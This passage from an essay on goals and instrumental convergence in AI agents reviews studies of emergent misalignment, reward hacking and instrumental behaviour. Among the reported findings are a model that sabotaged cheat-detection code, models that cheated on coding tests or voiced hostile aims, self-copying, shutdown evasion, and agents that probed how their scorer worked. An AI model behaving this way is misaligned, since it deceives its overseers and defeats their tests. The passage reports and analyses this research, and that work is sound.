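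The results may also differ for agents that act over several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to use a search tool. They tested it on questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as the nationality of a certain film's director. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and its base model solved 77. The two differed on six questions, of which the trained model solved five, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The comparison with a third model, trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 practice questions, is more convincing. Those two models differed on ten questions, and the one trained with reinforcement learning solved nine of them.

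*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports the original pattern again. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had missed. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result. The guide notes that 30 problems is a small sample and that the team had not tried anything like ProRL.

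These results show that ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers often narrows a model's range, but they don't show that it has to.

### A defect or a specialization

Whether the narrowing is a defect depends on how many attempts the model will get. In the ten-problem example, a model that gets one attempt at each problem would benefit from giving up the tenth problem for a much better chance on the other nine. An agent rewarded for right answers at the first attempt would want the same specialization. A paperclip maximizer that could build and test 256 designs using few resources would need only one of them to be excellent, so losing its rare good ideas could reduce its output.

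The last 15 passes in Chen and colleagues' experiment reduced the model's range by nearly five percentage points and raised its reliability by less than half a point. That is closer to waste than to specialization. Having a single objective did not cause it, since the remedy still trains the model on one kind of reward and only changes which problems receive most of the training. ProRL's wider variety of tasks did not prevent losses.

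None of these experiments includes anything like the paid agent. The base model has had less training, so it isn't an equal competitor. Both models acquired most of their knowledge from human text before reinforcement learning began.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

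Training on the same code didn't have this broad effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, so the code alone can't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what sort of person secretly gives a customer dangerous code, and that training made it behave more like that sort of person in general.

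MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began doing things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When asked to help with code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. The researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

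Context made a large difference here too. When the training instructions permitted cheating, the model still cheated nearly all the time, but its other bad behavior fell by 75% to 90%.

### What this implies for a clean split

Unlike Yudkowsky's penicillin calculation, these models don't seem to have a separate goal component that engineers could replace. If engineers tried to make a model want paperclips by rewarding it for producing them, they might also change how it treated customers and whether it told the truth. Those changes might depend on what its training data had taught it about people who behave that way. This supports the middle view, since what a model learns as fact about people appears to influence how it acts.

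The evidence is weaker against strong orthogonality. In both studies, bad conduct spread from one area to others, but neither study showed that this made the models worse at prediction or planning. Strong orthogonality also requires only one suitable design, which may not be a language model. The two studies do show that training on a narrow objective is an unreliable way to produce an agent with one narrow goal.

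### Testing for instrumental goals

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for instrumental convergence in language models. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks covering six kinds of behavior: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to share people's aims, and deception. They expected models trained directly with reinforcement learning to show more of these behaviors than models trained on human preferences. In one early case, a model told to make money copied itself.

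Each task describes a situation in words and asks the model what it would do. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the prompt asks it to include any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A second language model then scores the response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behavior. The instrumental rate is the percentage of responses that score at least 0.5.

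Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the tasks to follow one model through its training. OLMo-3-7B-Think is an open model whose makers released copies from many points in the process. It first learned to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour the better of two responses (preference training), and finally to get checkable answers right by reinforcement learning. Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 of these copies, including the following:

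| Stage | Instrumental rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning on checkable answers began. The peak is also the highest of 16 noisy measurements, so it probably overstates the true rate. The measurements on either side of it were 34.2% and 38.2%, and one task changes the rate by 1.3 points.

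The later fall is better supported. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and three started. For its two tests, the paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. A p-value is the probability of seeing a fall at least this large if training had made no difference. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the conclusion is the same, but the discrepancy is a reason to repeat the analysis. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

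### How far to trust the scores

A judge from another company agreed with the first an average of 68.75% of the time on whether a response was instrumental. Agreement was lowest at the peak, at 55%, little better than the 50% expected if both judges guessed at random. It was highest for the final model, at 88%, but two judges who each labelled a random 12% of responses instrumental would agree about 79% of the time. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than the rates.

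The limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) on each response may also be a problem. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so the limit may have cut off some later responses before they reached a plan that the judge would have marked.

Even with perfect judges, the benchmark would score a model's text rather than its goals. A model could describe how to avoid shutdown only because the prompt led it to, and one that had the goal of avoiding shutdown could leave this out of its answer. Alparslan and colleagues say that a lower score for pretending to share people's aims could mean that the model does less of this reasoning or that it expresses less of it.

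Bostrom's thesis concerns what would help an agent achieve its final goal, so the fall does not refute it. Surviving or acquiring money won't help a model solve a maths problem in the next few minutes, so this training gave it little reason to seek either. But the fall does count against the simpler prediction that more reinforcement learning always produces more talk of power and survival.

### Borrowed goals

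Heylighen would say that such tests look for goals of the model's own, which language models don't have. Living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, and he traces all such goals to that need. A language model would stop if the power failed, without having tried to prevent it. Developers and users select these models for being useful, which in his view makes them submissive rather than power-hungry. The models acquire preferences in training, but their goals come from users' requests.

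METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

This is consistent with Heylighen's claim about where goals come from, since the agents had a task, and anyone who wants to do well on a scored task has a reason to find out how the scoring works. But it weakens the reassurance he draws from that claim. An instrumental goal follows from the goal it serves, whether the agent has that goal for its own sake or took it from a prompt. A user can therefore supply a harmless goal and get an agent that pursues means the user never asked for.

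If Heylighen is right, a language model told to make paperclips is more like the paid agent than the paperclip maximizer, since it makes paperclips because someone asked it to. Its skill would then show what an agent can do with a goal someone else gave it, but not whether an agent that wanted only paperclips could have learned as much.
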